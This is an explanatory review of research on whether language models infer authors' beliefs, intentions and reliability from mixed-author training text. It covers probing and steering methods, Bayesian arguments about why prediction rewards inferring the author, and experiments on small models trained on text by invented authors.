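# Evidence that language models infer author identity, intent and truthfulness from mixed-author text

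## How a text predictor could come to model the authors behind the text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. After "The vaccine is safe for", it might give "children" a high probability and "bicycles" a tiny one. In symbols, the model is a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ over the next token $x_i$, given all the tokens before it. Developers train it on real text by adjusting its parameters (billions of them, in a large model) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. A model with only this training is called a pretrained model, or base model.

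Nothing in the training procedure refers to authors, but people wrote most of the text, and they disagreed, made mistakes and sometimes lied. Researchers have therefore asked whether a program that learns to predict such text also learns to infer who is writing, what the writer is trying to do and how far to believe the writer. Here, "infer" means only that the network's internal state comes to track some fact that shaped the text but that the text never states, such as whether the author was sincere. Statisticians call such a fact a latent variable. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models can predict how people's beliefs and goals relate to what they write, but denies that this makes the models human-like in any general sense.

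### A corpus that contradicts itself

Most of the training text for large models comes from the web, which contains writing by people who disagree with each other. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about COVID vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while InfoWars, a conspiracy site, claimed that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Both claims can appear in the same mixed-author corpus, meaning training text from many authors with conflicting beliefs and aims, mostly without labels for who wrote what or whether it is true.

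A corpus with many authors contradicts itself, with some passages saying that vaccines are safe and others denying it, but single documents are usually consistent. A health agency's page on vaccine safety does not go on to allege a plot by drug companies, and a conspiracy site rarely recommends a booster. Andreas bases his argument on this contrast, though he says only that documents are coherent "mostly, locally". He needs the qualification because a forum thread can have a dozen authors, a fact-check quotes the claim it rejects, and, as he notes, automated processes produce some text with no intention behind it.

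The choice of publishers also shows why inferring an author's name is different from inferring the author's reliability. In November 2025 the CDC replaced its web page on vaccines and autism, and its *Autism and Vaccines* now describes the statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim". FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* objected that numerous rigorous studies have found no link. WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) reports that an expert committee reviewed the question several times between 2002 and 2012 and consistently found no support for a causal relationship. Funk's *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (2026) reported that the CDC page changed again in July 2026 but kept its verdict. A corpus that spans those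 years contains opposite statements under the CDC's name. A cleaner example would contrast an unnamed health agency that reports the evidence accurately with a conspiracy site.

### Repeating the majority, or working out the author

Suppose 70% of the statements about vaccine safety in a corpus affirm that vaccines are safe and 30% deny it. In what Joshi and colleagues call the classic view of language models, a model asked about vaccine safety tends to produce the most frequent statement, whether or not it is true. In a subtler version, the model reproduces the frequencies, so it affirms that vaccines are safe 70% of the time, regardless of the preceding text.

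Such a model would predict whole documents badly. If a page makes ten claims about vaccine safety and the model draws each one independently at 70 to 30, all ten fall on the same side in only about 3% of pages, whereas nearly every page in the corpus takes one side. A different model could use the opening to infer what kind of author is writing, then predict what that kind of author would write next. It would put nearly all its probability on the agency's statement after a measured opening full of sample sizes, and on the conspiracy site's after an opening about what "they" are hiding. Both models can have the same 70 to 30 split across the whole corpus, but the second predicts individual pages far better. Bayes's rule extends this advantage into a general argument for author inference.

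A model might continue the conspiracy page in kind only because "cover-up" and "toxins" tend to occur near each other, not because it models an author. Unfamiliar content helps to separate the two explanations. Andreas imagines a text that offers the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has written such a text, so counts of neighbouring words are little help, and a plausible continuation depends on predicting what else a person with this belief would believe.

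Joshi and colleagues suggest how such predictions could carry from one subject to another. No author is right about everything or writes about every subject. A health agency, for example, publishes nothing about the moon landings. But reliable authors in different fields may share features, such as a formal style, and a model could group them into a cluster, which Joshi and colleagues call a persona. A model that places a new page in the reliable cluster has some basis for predicting the page's claims, even if its training text includes nothing by that author on the topic.

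### The author, the user and the assistant

Most people encounter language models as chat assistants, where the word "author" becomes ambiguous. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. A pretrained model can already act as a crude assistant if developers give it a document formatted as a dialogue and have it complete the Assistant's turns. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations before the request. Developers then make a post-trained model by training the pretrained model further on dialogues and reinforcing the responses they prefer. Fine-tuning is the broader term for further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

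A worried parent might paste a paragraph from the conspiracy site into a chat and ask whether it is true. The author is whoever wrote the paragraph. The user is the parent, who may believe none of it. The Assistant is the character whose reply the model predicts, and Marks and colleagues treat that character as a very different kind of thing from the network that generates it. A model could represent the author as unreliable, the parent as anxious and the Assistant as well informed, all at once. A finding that a model "represents untruthfulness" should therefore specify whether the untruthfulness is the author's, the user's or the Assistant's.

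Post-training also makes it harder to tell where a representation came from. Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training refines one of them, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic adds that longer post-training, which developers already scaled up substantially in 2025, might make assistants less persona-like. A representation found in a post-trained model therefore may not come from next-token prediction alone. Joshi and colleagues, for example, tested for a truthful persona in Alpaca, which had been instruction-tuned after pretraining.

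### Reading and changing activations

As a network processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. The last token of the first paragraph on the agency's page has one such list, $h$, and the last token of the first paragraph on the conspiracy page has another.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict one property from those numbers. It computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ converts the score into a prediction. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to examples with known labels, such as "agency" or "conspiracy site". Andreas trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia whose authors held different sets of beliefs, and a linear probe on the fifth token of each article correctly identified the author's type for 98% of held-out articles.

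Steering means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The usual method is to average the activations for each of two kinds of text, subtract one average from the other to get a direction $v$, and replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the "conspiracy site minus agency" direction represents what it seems to, adding it while a model continues a neutral page should produce conspiratorial text. Andreas instead set the starting state of his encyclopedia network to the average for one author type, and the network then wrote that type's propositions 89% of the time.

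A probe can score highly by learning the task from its own training labels, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that labelled each word with its part of speech, one of 45 tags. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the assignments. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The probe with the hidden layer can memorise almost any labelling, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about the network.

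Control tasks are awkward to apply to author identity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Authorship is a property of a whole document. Researchers can compare the results with those of the same probe on a network with random parameters. This is a demanding comparison because even random features carry a good deal of readable information. Researchers can also test the probe on topics absent from its training data, in case it has learned only that angry pages about vaccines tend to come from one side.

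None of these controls shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov notes that the probe and the model are separate systems. Researchers freeze the trained model before fitting the probe to its activations, so the probe's score doesn't affect the model's predictions. He describes experiments in which probes could still learn to predict a property after it had been made useless for the model's task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. A low score doesn't rule out that the model uses the information, since the probe may just have been too simple.

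To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. Besides steering, they can delete the probe's direction $w$ by replacing each activation $h$ with $h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}w$, and see whether behaviour changes. Behaviour may stay the same because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere, or change because the deletion damaged a neighbouring feature. Barez and colleagues regard steering as evidence of causal influence, but they warn that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another, and that adding it can disturb several features at once.

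### Four claims and the evidence for each

It is easy to slide between four claims about all this, and evidence for an earlier one does not establish a later one.

(a) The text carries information about its author. One can test this without a language model by checking whether a human reader or a word-counting classifier can tell agency pages from conspiracy pages. This information limits what any model can infer about the author. Almost anyone could have written "Vaccines are safe", so no amount of training will enable a model to infer who wrote it from that sentence alone.

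(b) The model represents that information. Probes bear on this claim, provided that they come with controls.

(c) The representation changes the output. Evidence for this has to come from interventions such as steering or deletion. Behavioural tests provide only part of the evidence. If a researcher replaces the agency's name with the conspiracy site's at the top of a prompt and the continuation changes, the output depends on the name, but the test does not show which internal representation caused the change. Andreas states (b) and (c) as separate theses and looks for separate evidence for each.

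(d) The representation lets the model pick out what the writer meant, or what is true. These can differ. The conspiracy site's writer may be sincere, in which case a model can recover his meaning perfectly and still reproduce a falsehood. And (c) can make this worse, because a model that correctly identifies such a writer will write more false sentences in his manner.

A test of the half of (d) that concerns truth needs cases where the right answer is known and differs from what is popular or sounds respectable. Joshi and colleagues count a text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field accept, and they leave open whether a truthful persona captures truth or only surface features that go with it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests roughly this difference. The prompt contains obviously true or false examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance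 began in Japan. The model then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that relies on what sounds true will do badly. Performance rose and fell during pretraining and did not improve steadily.

A preference for true statements would not prove that author inference produced it, either. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and with no invented authors to tell apart. The natural test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer, and it misleads. If errors can take $N$ forms, a model that merely copies frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and $0.5/N$ to each wrong one, so it wins the comparison while preferring nothing.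 Krestnikov instead measured

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

which is exactly one half for a frequency copier.

When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59.0% of the time, and smaller models showed no preference for it. A model can therefore come to favour the truth somewhat just because mistakes don't follow a consistent pattern. A conspiracy site with a settled doctrine is closer to Krestnikov's other condition, in which the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule. In that condition, models of every size preferred the correct answer only 43.5% to 48.8% of the time, and Krestnikov attributes the rates below 50% to the false answers being slightly shorter. The models did favour correct answers over one false rule of a different design, which changed only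 the first multiplication in a derivation. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for this exception.

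## The theoretical argument that prediction rewards inferring the author

A health officer believes that a vaccine is safe and wants parents to have their children vaccinated. She decides to reassure them, and writes a page that sets out the trial results. Andreas builds his argument on this ordinary sequence. He borrows the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in 1987, and applies it to the production of text. An author has beliefs $B$ about the state of the world and desires $D$ about how things should turn out. These lead the author to a communicative intention $I$, a plan to convey something to readers so that they act as the author wishes. The intention then produces an utterance $U$, the text itself. As a chain of probabilities,

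$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

The corpus contains only $U$. Summing over everything hidden gives

$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(U \mid I)\, p(I \mid B, D)\, p(B, D),$$

and Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of this distribution. A model could in principle match $p(U)$ without ever computing the terms on the right. But the start of a page narrows down which beliefs and desires could have produced it, and those beliefs and desires shape the rest of the page. A model that predicts the rest well has to respect that constraint somehow.

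Andreas defines a belief as any part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. Neither definition requires a human mind. He calls his account a simplification, since emotions and other states of mind also affect what people write.

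He then makes two claims about language models. The first (C1) is that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of people the text mentions. The second (C2) is that these representations cause the model's output, much as a person's state of mind causes what they write.

The hedges in C1 matter, as Andreas's own examples show. He gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat expect the bowling ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. The same model also wrote about a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died,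 and whose mother always made it for them in childhood. No author with a coherent set of memories would write that. (OpenAI had post-trained this version to follow instructions, so these examples illustrate the claims but don't isolate what prediction alone teaches.)

In this picture, a belief belongs to the author whom the model represents in a given context, not to the model. Andreas holds that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about a disputed proposition. The question "Does the model believe that vaccines are safe?" therefore has no answer without a specified context. After the health officer's first paragraph, the model may represent an author who believes vaccines are safe, and after the conspiracy site's first paragraph, an author who doesn't.

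A model that generates text without a prompt starts with no particular author. Each token it samples narrows the range of authors who could have written the text so far, and later tokens have to fit that range. A human author has beliefs before starting to write, while the model arrives at an author partly by chance, but Andreas notes that the effect on later text is the same.

### Updating on two kinds of author

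Suppose that half the authors in a corpus make true statements 95% of the time, and the other half 50% of the time, as if they tossed a coin. Let $r$ be the probability that the author of the current page is one of the reliable ones. Then the next statement is true with probability

$$0.95\,r + 0.5\,(1 - r) = 0.5 + 0.45\,r.$$

Before any evidence $r$ is 0.5, which gives 0.725. If the page opens with two true statements, Bayes's rule gives

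$$r = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95^2}{0.5 \times 0.95^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.78,$$

and the probability that the third statement is true rises to 0.85. If the page opens with two false statements, $r$ falls to about 0.01 and the probability drops to 0.50.

| Statements so far | Probability that the author is reliable | Probability that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.725 |
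| one true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| two true | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| one true, one false | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| two false | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A true statement multiplies the odds that the author is reliable by 1.9, because careless authors are often right too. A false statement divides the odds by ten, so it takes four true statements to offset it.

Training penalises a model by $-\log_2 p$ bits when it gave probability $p$ to what came next. A predictor that ignores the author and always assigns a probability of 0.725 has an average loss of about 0.85 bits per statement. A predictor given the type of author would have an average loss of about 0.64 bits. Inferring the type of author can therefore reduce the loss by up to 0.21 bits per statement, and a predictor that infers the type from the page gets closer to the full reduction as the page goes on.

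Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, put this argument in a general form. They call a summary $s$ of the text so far predictively sufficient if the next item depends on the text only through the summary:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

In the two-author example, $r$ is such a summary. Once a predictor has $r$, the earlier statements tell it nothing more. With any list of candidate authors $h$, and statements that are independent once the author is fixed, the best prediction is

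$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_h p(x_{n+1} \mid h)\, p(h \mid x_{1:n}),$$

so the probabilities $p(h \mid x_{1:n})$ are all that the predictor needs to keep. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model that predicts perfectly should have a predictively sufficient summary in its embedding, the list of activations from which it computes the next-token probabilities.

The example assumes that the model can tell whether earlier statements were true, but a language model receives only text. To lower its estimate of an author's truthfulness after a false statement, the model needs some way to recognise the falsehood or some other sign of what kind of author is writing. Two accounts of how models could learn truthfulness differ mainly in how they explain this step.

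### Recognising reliable authors by their manner or by their accuracy

Joshi and colleagues base their argument on signs of the author in the text. Under their persona hypothesis, a persona generates authors with similar beliefs and habits, $\theta_{\text{agent}} \sim p(\cdot \mid \lambda_{\text{persona}})$, and each author generates text, $x \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta_{\text{agent}})$. Since no author is right about everything, a model can't learn a general notion of truth by imitating one writer. It has to connect reliable authors in different fields through features their texts share.

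The hypothesis is that models infer the persona from the context, represent it in their activations and write accordingly, and that they can do this only if the truthful authors in the corpus share features. The second part makes the hypothesis testable, because it predicts that a model trained on a corpus whose truthful authors have nothing in common will not form a general representation of truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues tested this on small models trained on arithmetic by invented authors.

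Joshi and colleagues leave open which shared features a model uses to group statements, which may make their hypothesis too flexible. They mention, for example, that a model could use the labels fact-checking sites give to true and false claims, and they count this as compatible with their account. If any shared feature will do, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis, other than a corpus with no shared features. And if the shared feature is only a formal style, a model would group a crank who learns to write formally with the truthful authors. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that, on their hypothesis, a model could not extend truthfulness to contexts in which it saw no true statements during training.

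In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which needs no stylistic cue. It holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that has stored the fact that the moon landing happened can detect that the claim contradicts it and raise the probability of another falsehood. The calculation is the same as in the two-author case, except that the model uses stored facts instead of a marking scheme.

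The hypothesis could explain how a model comes to represent "this text is accurate" as one general property, but only once the model has memorised many separate facts. It doesn't explain how the model learned which answers were true. In Ravfogel and colleagues' setup, the true answer to a question is the one that appears most often in training. If most authors in a corpus repeat the same misconception, the model treats the misconception as true and the authors who correct it as unreliable.

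The two accounts overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues contrast theirs with persona-based explanations, which they say rely on surface correlations between words and truthfulness. But Joshi and colleagues include both formality and consistency with certain facts among the features that reliable authors might share, and Ravfogel and colleagues also present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. Real pages usually contain both kinds of evidence, so a model trained on them could use both.

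### What one bit about truth is worth

The co-occurrence hypothesis is simple enough that one can calculate exactly how much a model gains by tracking truth. Ravfogel and colleagues consider texts made of two questions and two answers, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Each text has a hidden truth bit $T$. The bit is 1 with probability $\rho$, in which case both answers are correct. Otherwise it is 0, and both answers come at random from a list of $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible answers.

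Consider the loss on the second answer, $y'$. A model that ignores $T$ gives the correct answer probability $\alpha = \rho + (1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|$, and gives each wrong answer $\beta = (1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|$. Its average loss is the entropy of that distribution,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T} = -\alpha \log_2 \alpha - (|\mathcal{A}| - 1)\,\beta \log_2 \beta.$$

A model that knows $T$ loses nothing on truthful texts, because it has memorised the correct answer. On false texts it can only guess, which costs $\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$. Its average loss is

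$$\mathcal{L}_T = (1-\rho) \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|.$$

When the list of answers is very long, a random guess almost never hits the correct one, so $\alpha$ approaches $\rho$ and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T} \approx -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) + (1-\rho)\log_2|\mathcal{A}|.$$

The last term is $\mathcal{L}_T$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T} - \mathcal{L}_T \;\to\; H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

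which is the binary entropy of the rate of truthful texts. Both models face the same uncertainty about *which* wrong answer a false text will give. The model that ignores $T$ also faces uncertainty about whether the text is false, and $H_2(\rho)$ measures that extra uncertainty.

The saving is largest, at 1 bit per answer, when half the texts are truthful. It falls to 0.72 bits when 80% are truthful, about 0.08 at 99%, and about 0.01 at 99.9%. The incentive to track truthfulness is therefore weakest in the most truthful corpora, where a model that treats every text as truthful will rarely be wrong.

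The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the model has memorised every correct answer and that the two answers in a text are always both truthful or both random. It also assumes that the informed model is given $T$, whereas a real model would have to infer it from the first answer, and that false answers are uniform over a very long list. With only two possible answers, as in a yes-or-no question, a random answer is right half the time, and the saving at $\rho = 0.5$ drops from 1 bit to 0.31. The saving in the two-author example was lower still, at 0.21 bits, because that example also has two outcomes per statement and its reliable authors make occasional mistakes.

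The assumption that errors are uniform may matter most. A conspiracy site gives the same wrong answer every time rather than picking one at random. Suppose that each question has one stock false answer, which every false text uses. A model that knows $T$ can then predict both kinds of text perfectly, and the saving is again exactly $H_2(\rho)$, regardless of which answers are correct. But $T$ now separates two doctrines rather than predictable truth from unpredictable error. If half the texts follow each doctrine, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change any prediction.

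Krestnikov reports an experiment on mathematics problems that points the same way. He held the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied only the rule for choosing which one appeared in the corpus. When models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could learn this rule, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 55% to 43%. The models thus gave more weight to wrong answers when those were predictable, but they had not switched to the false rule, since they still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer chosen for the corpus.

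### Whether falsehoods cluster in real documents

Both the two-author example and the entropy calculation assume that truthfulness clusters by document. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a dataset that labels whether each event mentioned in a document is certain, possible or certain not to have happened. They kept only the labels that expressed certainty, which left 71,274 mentions in 2,913 documents. Of these mentions, 2.09% were what they call "certain-false". The probability that two mentions from the same document were both certain-false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance. They concluded that false assertions tend to cluster in the same article, and that a language model therefore benefits from tracking truth.

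The label does not support that conclusion. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as marking an event that, according to the text, certainly did not happen. In one example, a driver braked and reversed the engine but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the label because the driver did not stop, although the sentence may be an accurate report. The annotators treated the document as the standard source and used no outside knowledge, so if an article flatly asserted that NASA staged the moon landings, they would mark the staging as certainly true.

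The documents are also an unlikely place to find false assertions. They come from the underlying dataset, *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), and are the introductory sections of English Wikipedia articles about events, although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. Nearly a third concern military conflicts and about a tenth hurricanes. Some report disputed claims, such as one about a 2014 bus bombing in the Philippines, after which people claimed that militants had threatened the bus company for refusing to pay them protection money. But Li and colleagues' rules mark such claims as merely possible, because they come from people in the document, and Ravfogel and colleagues discarded every label short of certainty. Their analysis therefore excluded the cases most likely to involve a false claim.

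So the statistic shows that events that didn't happen cluster in encyclopedia articles. This is unsurprising, since an article about a failed siege will mention several things the besiegers didn't manage to do. Part of the clustering could come from the annotation guidelines, under which the label for an event that didn't happen also applies to the events marked as its preconditions.

Even if the label meant what Ravfogel and colleagues need it to mean, the clustering would be weak evidence. Finding one certain-false mention raises the probability that another mention in the same document is certain-false from about 2% to about 4%, whereas in their idealised setup it rises to 100%. With many possible answers, correlation as weak as that in the Wikipedia articles would reduce a model's loss by roughly 0.0003 bits per answer, compared with 0.15 bits for perfect correlation at the same rate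 of falsehood. Testing the hypothesis would require documents by many authors, with each claim checked against evidence from outside the document. MAVEN-FACT can't show whether people who are wrong about the moon landings are wrong about other things more often than average, though that remains plausible.

### From good prediction to an internal representation

Even if authors do differ in the way the argument needs, the argument shows only that a model that predicts optimally behaves *as if* it had inferred the author. In the two-author example, a predictor could store $r$, store the numbers of true and false statements so far and convert them into a probability at the last step, or keep the whole page and recompute everything each time. These methods give identical predictions, so testing the output can't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't distinguish them either, because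 each one is predictively sufficient.

Their experiments are more informative about what networks actually do. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences of numbers drawn from bell curves with varying centres and spreads. The embedding after ten numbers had 128 entries, enough to store all ten. A probe could read off the quantities needed to estimate the centre and spread, and could recover the tenth number exactly, but it recovered the other nine only roughly. These networks had summarised the sequence in that embedding rather than simply copying it. However, sequences of random numbers are very different from the text of a web page.

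In the two-author example, the probability that the next statement is true is $0.5 + 0.45r$, so a probe that appears to read the author's reliability might only be reading the model's forecast of the next statement on a different scale. To distinguish the two, researchers need cases in which two hidden states lead to the same next token but diverge later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied transformers trained on sequences from processes with hidden states. They found that the activations linearly encode the probabilities of those states, including information about the entire future beyond the next token.

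*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) treats this as necessary for a transformer to minimise its loss. It is clearly necessary for a recurrent network, which passes only a summary forward and can't go back for anything it left out. A transformer can consult every earlier token at each prediction, so it could put off working out anything it doesn't need yet. So it is informative that Shai and colleagues' transformers carried the extra information anyway, but this is an experimental result about simple artificial processes and doesn't follow from the prediction task itself.

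Training also rewards only distinctions that affect the text. Suppose one man sincerely believes that vaccines cause cancer and wants to warn people, while another doesn't believe it and wants to sell supplements. In Andreas's model they differ in both $B$ and $D$. But if they write the same pages equally often, they contribute identically to $p(U)$, and a model can't learn to tell them apart from any amount of text. If the seller's pages tend to end with a link to his shop, training rewards the model for detecting earlier signs that a sales pitch is coming. It doesn't reward detecting a deceptive author who imitates reliable ones closely enough. It does reward many distinctions that have nothing to do with anyone's mind, such as which template a website uses.

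Models may also fail to learn distinctions that would improve their predictions. Andreas compares the problem to grammar induction, the task of recovering the grammatical structure of sentences from unlabelled text. Such learning often settles on the wrong hidden variables because the learner's assumptions don't match the data, several explanations fit equally well, or training gets stuck. Inferring the right goals also isn't enough to predict how a strategic author will pursue them. The model has to work out the author's plan, and Andreas points out that standard planning methods rely on open-ended search, which a network of fixed depth can't generally approximate. In grammar induction, even tens of annotated examples improved results dramatically, and he suggests that a small number of documents labelled with their authors' beliefs and goals might do the same for language models.

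## Small models trained on text by invented authors

Nobody has a record of what every author on the open web believed, so nobody can check whether a network has inferred those beliefs correctly. Several researchers have therefore invented authors, decided what each one believes, and trained a small network only on text they wrote for those authors. The network can't have picked up a notion of reliability from anywhere else, and the researchers can compare its inferences with the right answers. However, most of these texts are lists of propositions, sums or pairs of facts, so they are less realistic than ordinary writing.

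### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions about a toy world, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes about a third of the articles, and each article consists of ten propositions drawn at random from those its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older type of recurrent network, and this one carried its summary of the text forward as a list of 512 numbers. Special tokens marked where each article began and ended, but nothing indicated its author.

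An O-type author can make several statements without contradicting himself. Suppose that the A and B sets are equally large and don't overlap (Andreas says only that they are distinct), and that each proposition is one token. An O-type author's first five statements would then all come from the same set one time in sixteen, and the article so far would look exactly like the work of an A-type or B-type author. Even an ideal reader could identify the type of only about 98% of authors at that point. Andreas's probe scored 98% at the fifth token, so on these assumptions the network had retained nearly all the information in the text about its author's type.

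The articles that the network generated showed the same structure. 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A single stray proposition turns an A-type article into an O-type one, which may be why the last figure is a little over a third. This may also explain why, when Andreas started the network from the average A-type state, the 11% of samples that were not A-type were all O-type.

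The network may have learned only that A-type propositions tend to follow A-type propositions. In this corpus that is nearly the same as learning the author's type, but the two lead to different predictions after a mixed opening. If an article starts with four propositions from the A set and one from the B set, its author must be O-type, and the next proposition is equally likely to come from either set. A rule based on the proportions so far would favour the A set by four to one. Andreas doesn't report the network's predictions after such openings.

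In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) made a more exact comparison with ideal inference, though their "authors" were only random processes. In the simplest case, they trained a small transformer on sequences of zeros and ones, each generated by a coin that gave a one either 20% or 80% of the time. The network wasn't told which coin produced each sequence. They trained a second network on coins of every possible bias, then tested both networks on the 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two ideal Bayesian predictors with the same background knowledge, the difference was 2.290 bits. The first network therefore benefited almost exactly as much as an ideal predictor would from there being only two kinds of coin.

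Their harder sources show how much network size and the amount of training can matter. In one family, each symbol stood for a pair of hidden values, and the code changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of two-layer networks was 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. This was slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the hidden pairs (0.124). For eight-layer networks with more training, the gap was 0.040, against 0.038 for the ideal predictor. So a small network may fail to infer something about its source simply because it has too few layers or too little training.

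Real documents can also change author partway through, for example at a quotation. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on sources that never changed, then switched the source after 256 tokens without any signal. Each source consisted of two independent processes running side by side. Replacing both processes increased the network's loss by 0.350 bits per token, very close to the 0.345 expected from doubling the increase for one. Feder and Urbanke had predicted this doubling from an ideal predictor that assumes a single unchanging source. A model that has seen only single-author documents may therefore misread quotations in a predictable way. But web text contains many quotations, so a model trained on it could learn when the author changes.

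Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used data closer to prose than coins or abstract symbols. Google's Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, wrote 400,000 short, ordinary-looking documents. At every token, Jerpelea steered the model along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. The directions were arranged in a ring, and a random process kept each one for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a network of 110 million parameters from scratch on the documents alone.

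A linear probe on the new network identified the current direction 57.7% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, and an ideal observer with full knowledge of the steered model and the random process got 76.2%. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, scored about 52% on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from evidence in recent words, and only a little from knowledge of how the directions followed one another. A network trained on unsteered text also beat chance, because the eight directions correspond to features that occur in ordinary writing. The experiment suggests that networks can track a hidden influence on natural-looking text, though less completely than Andreas's network tracked his authors, and the hidden influence here was not an author or a belief.

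### Predicting an author on an unfamiliar subject

The persona hypothesis also requires a model to predict how reliable an author will be on subjects it has never seen that author write about. Joshi and colleagues tested this with arithmetic. They invented operators, each with two readings, and randomly labelled one reading true and the other false. For one operator, the true reading of $x\ \text{op}\ y$ is the first two digits of $x + x$. The false reading adds the last digit of $x + y$ to the first two digits of $y$. For example, 57 op 34 is 11 on the true reading and 35 on the false one.

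Each line of the corpus names an author and then gives an equation. Reliable authors use an operator's true meaning at a fixed rate between 80% and 100%, and unreliable authors do so at a rate between 0% and 20%. The network is a four-layer transformer.

The main test had seven authors, A to G, and four operators. In the training corpus, A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only three. D was unreliable on all three, G was reliable on all three, and E and F were in between. Joshi and colleagues asked the network to complete equations by D, E, F and G that used the fourth operator. The network could learn both readings of that operator from A, B and C, but it had no direct evidence of which one G would use.

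In one version of the corpus, A and B were reliable on every operator and C was unreliable on every operator. The network favoured the true answer for G and the false answer for D. Across ten runs with different operator definitions, its behaviour varied much less for G and D than for E and F. In the other version, A, B and C were each reliable on only two operators, with little overlap between them. The clear pattern disappeared, and the network favoured the false answer even for G, the most reliable of the four. Joshi and colleagues explain that the fully observed author most like G on the other operators used the false reading of the fourth.

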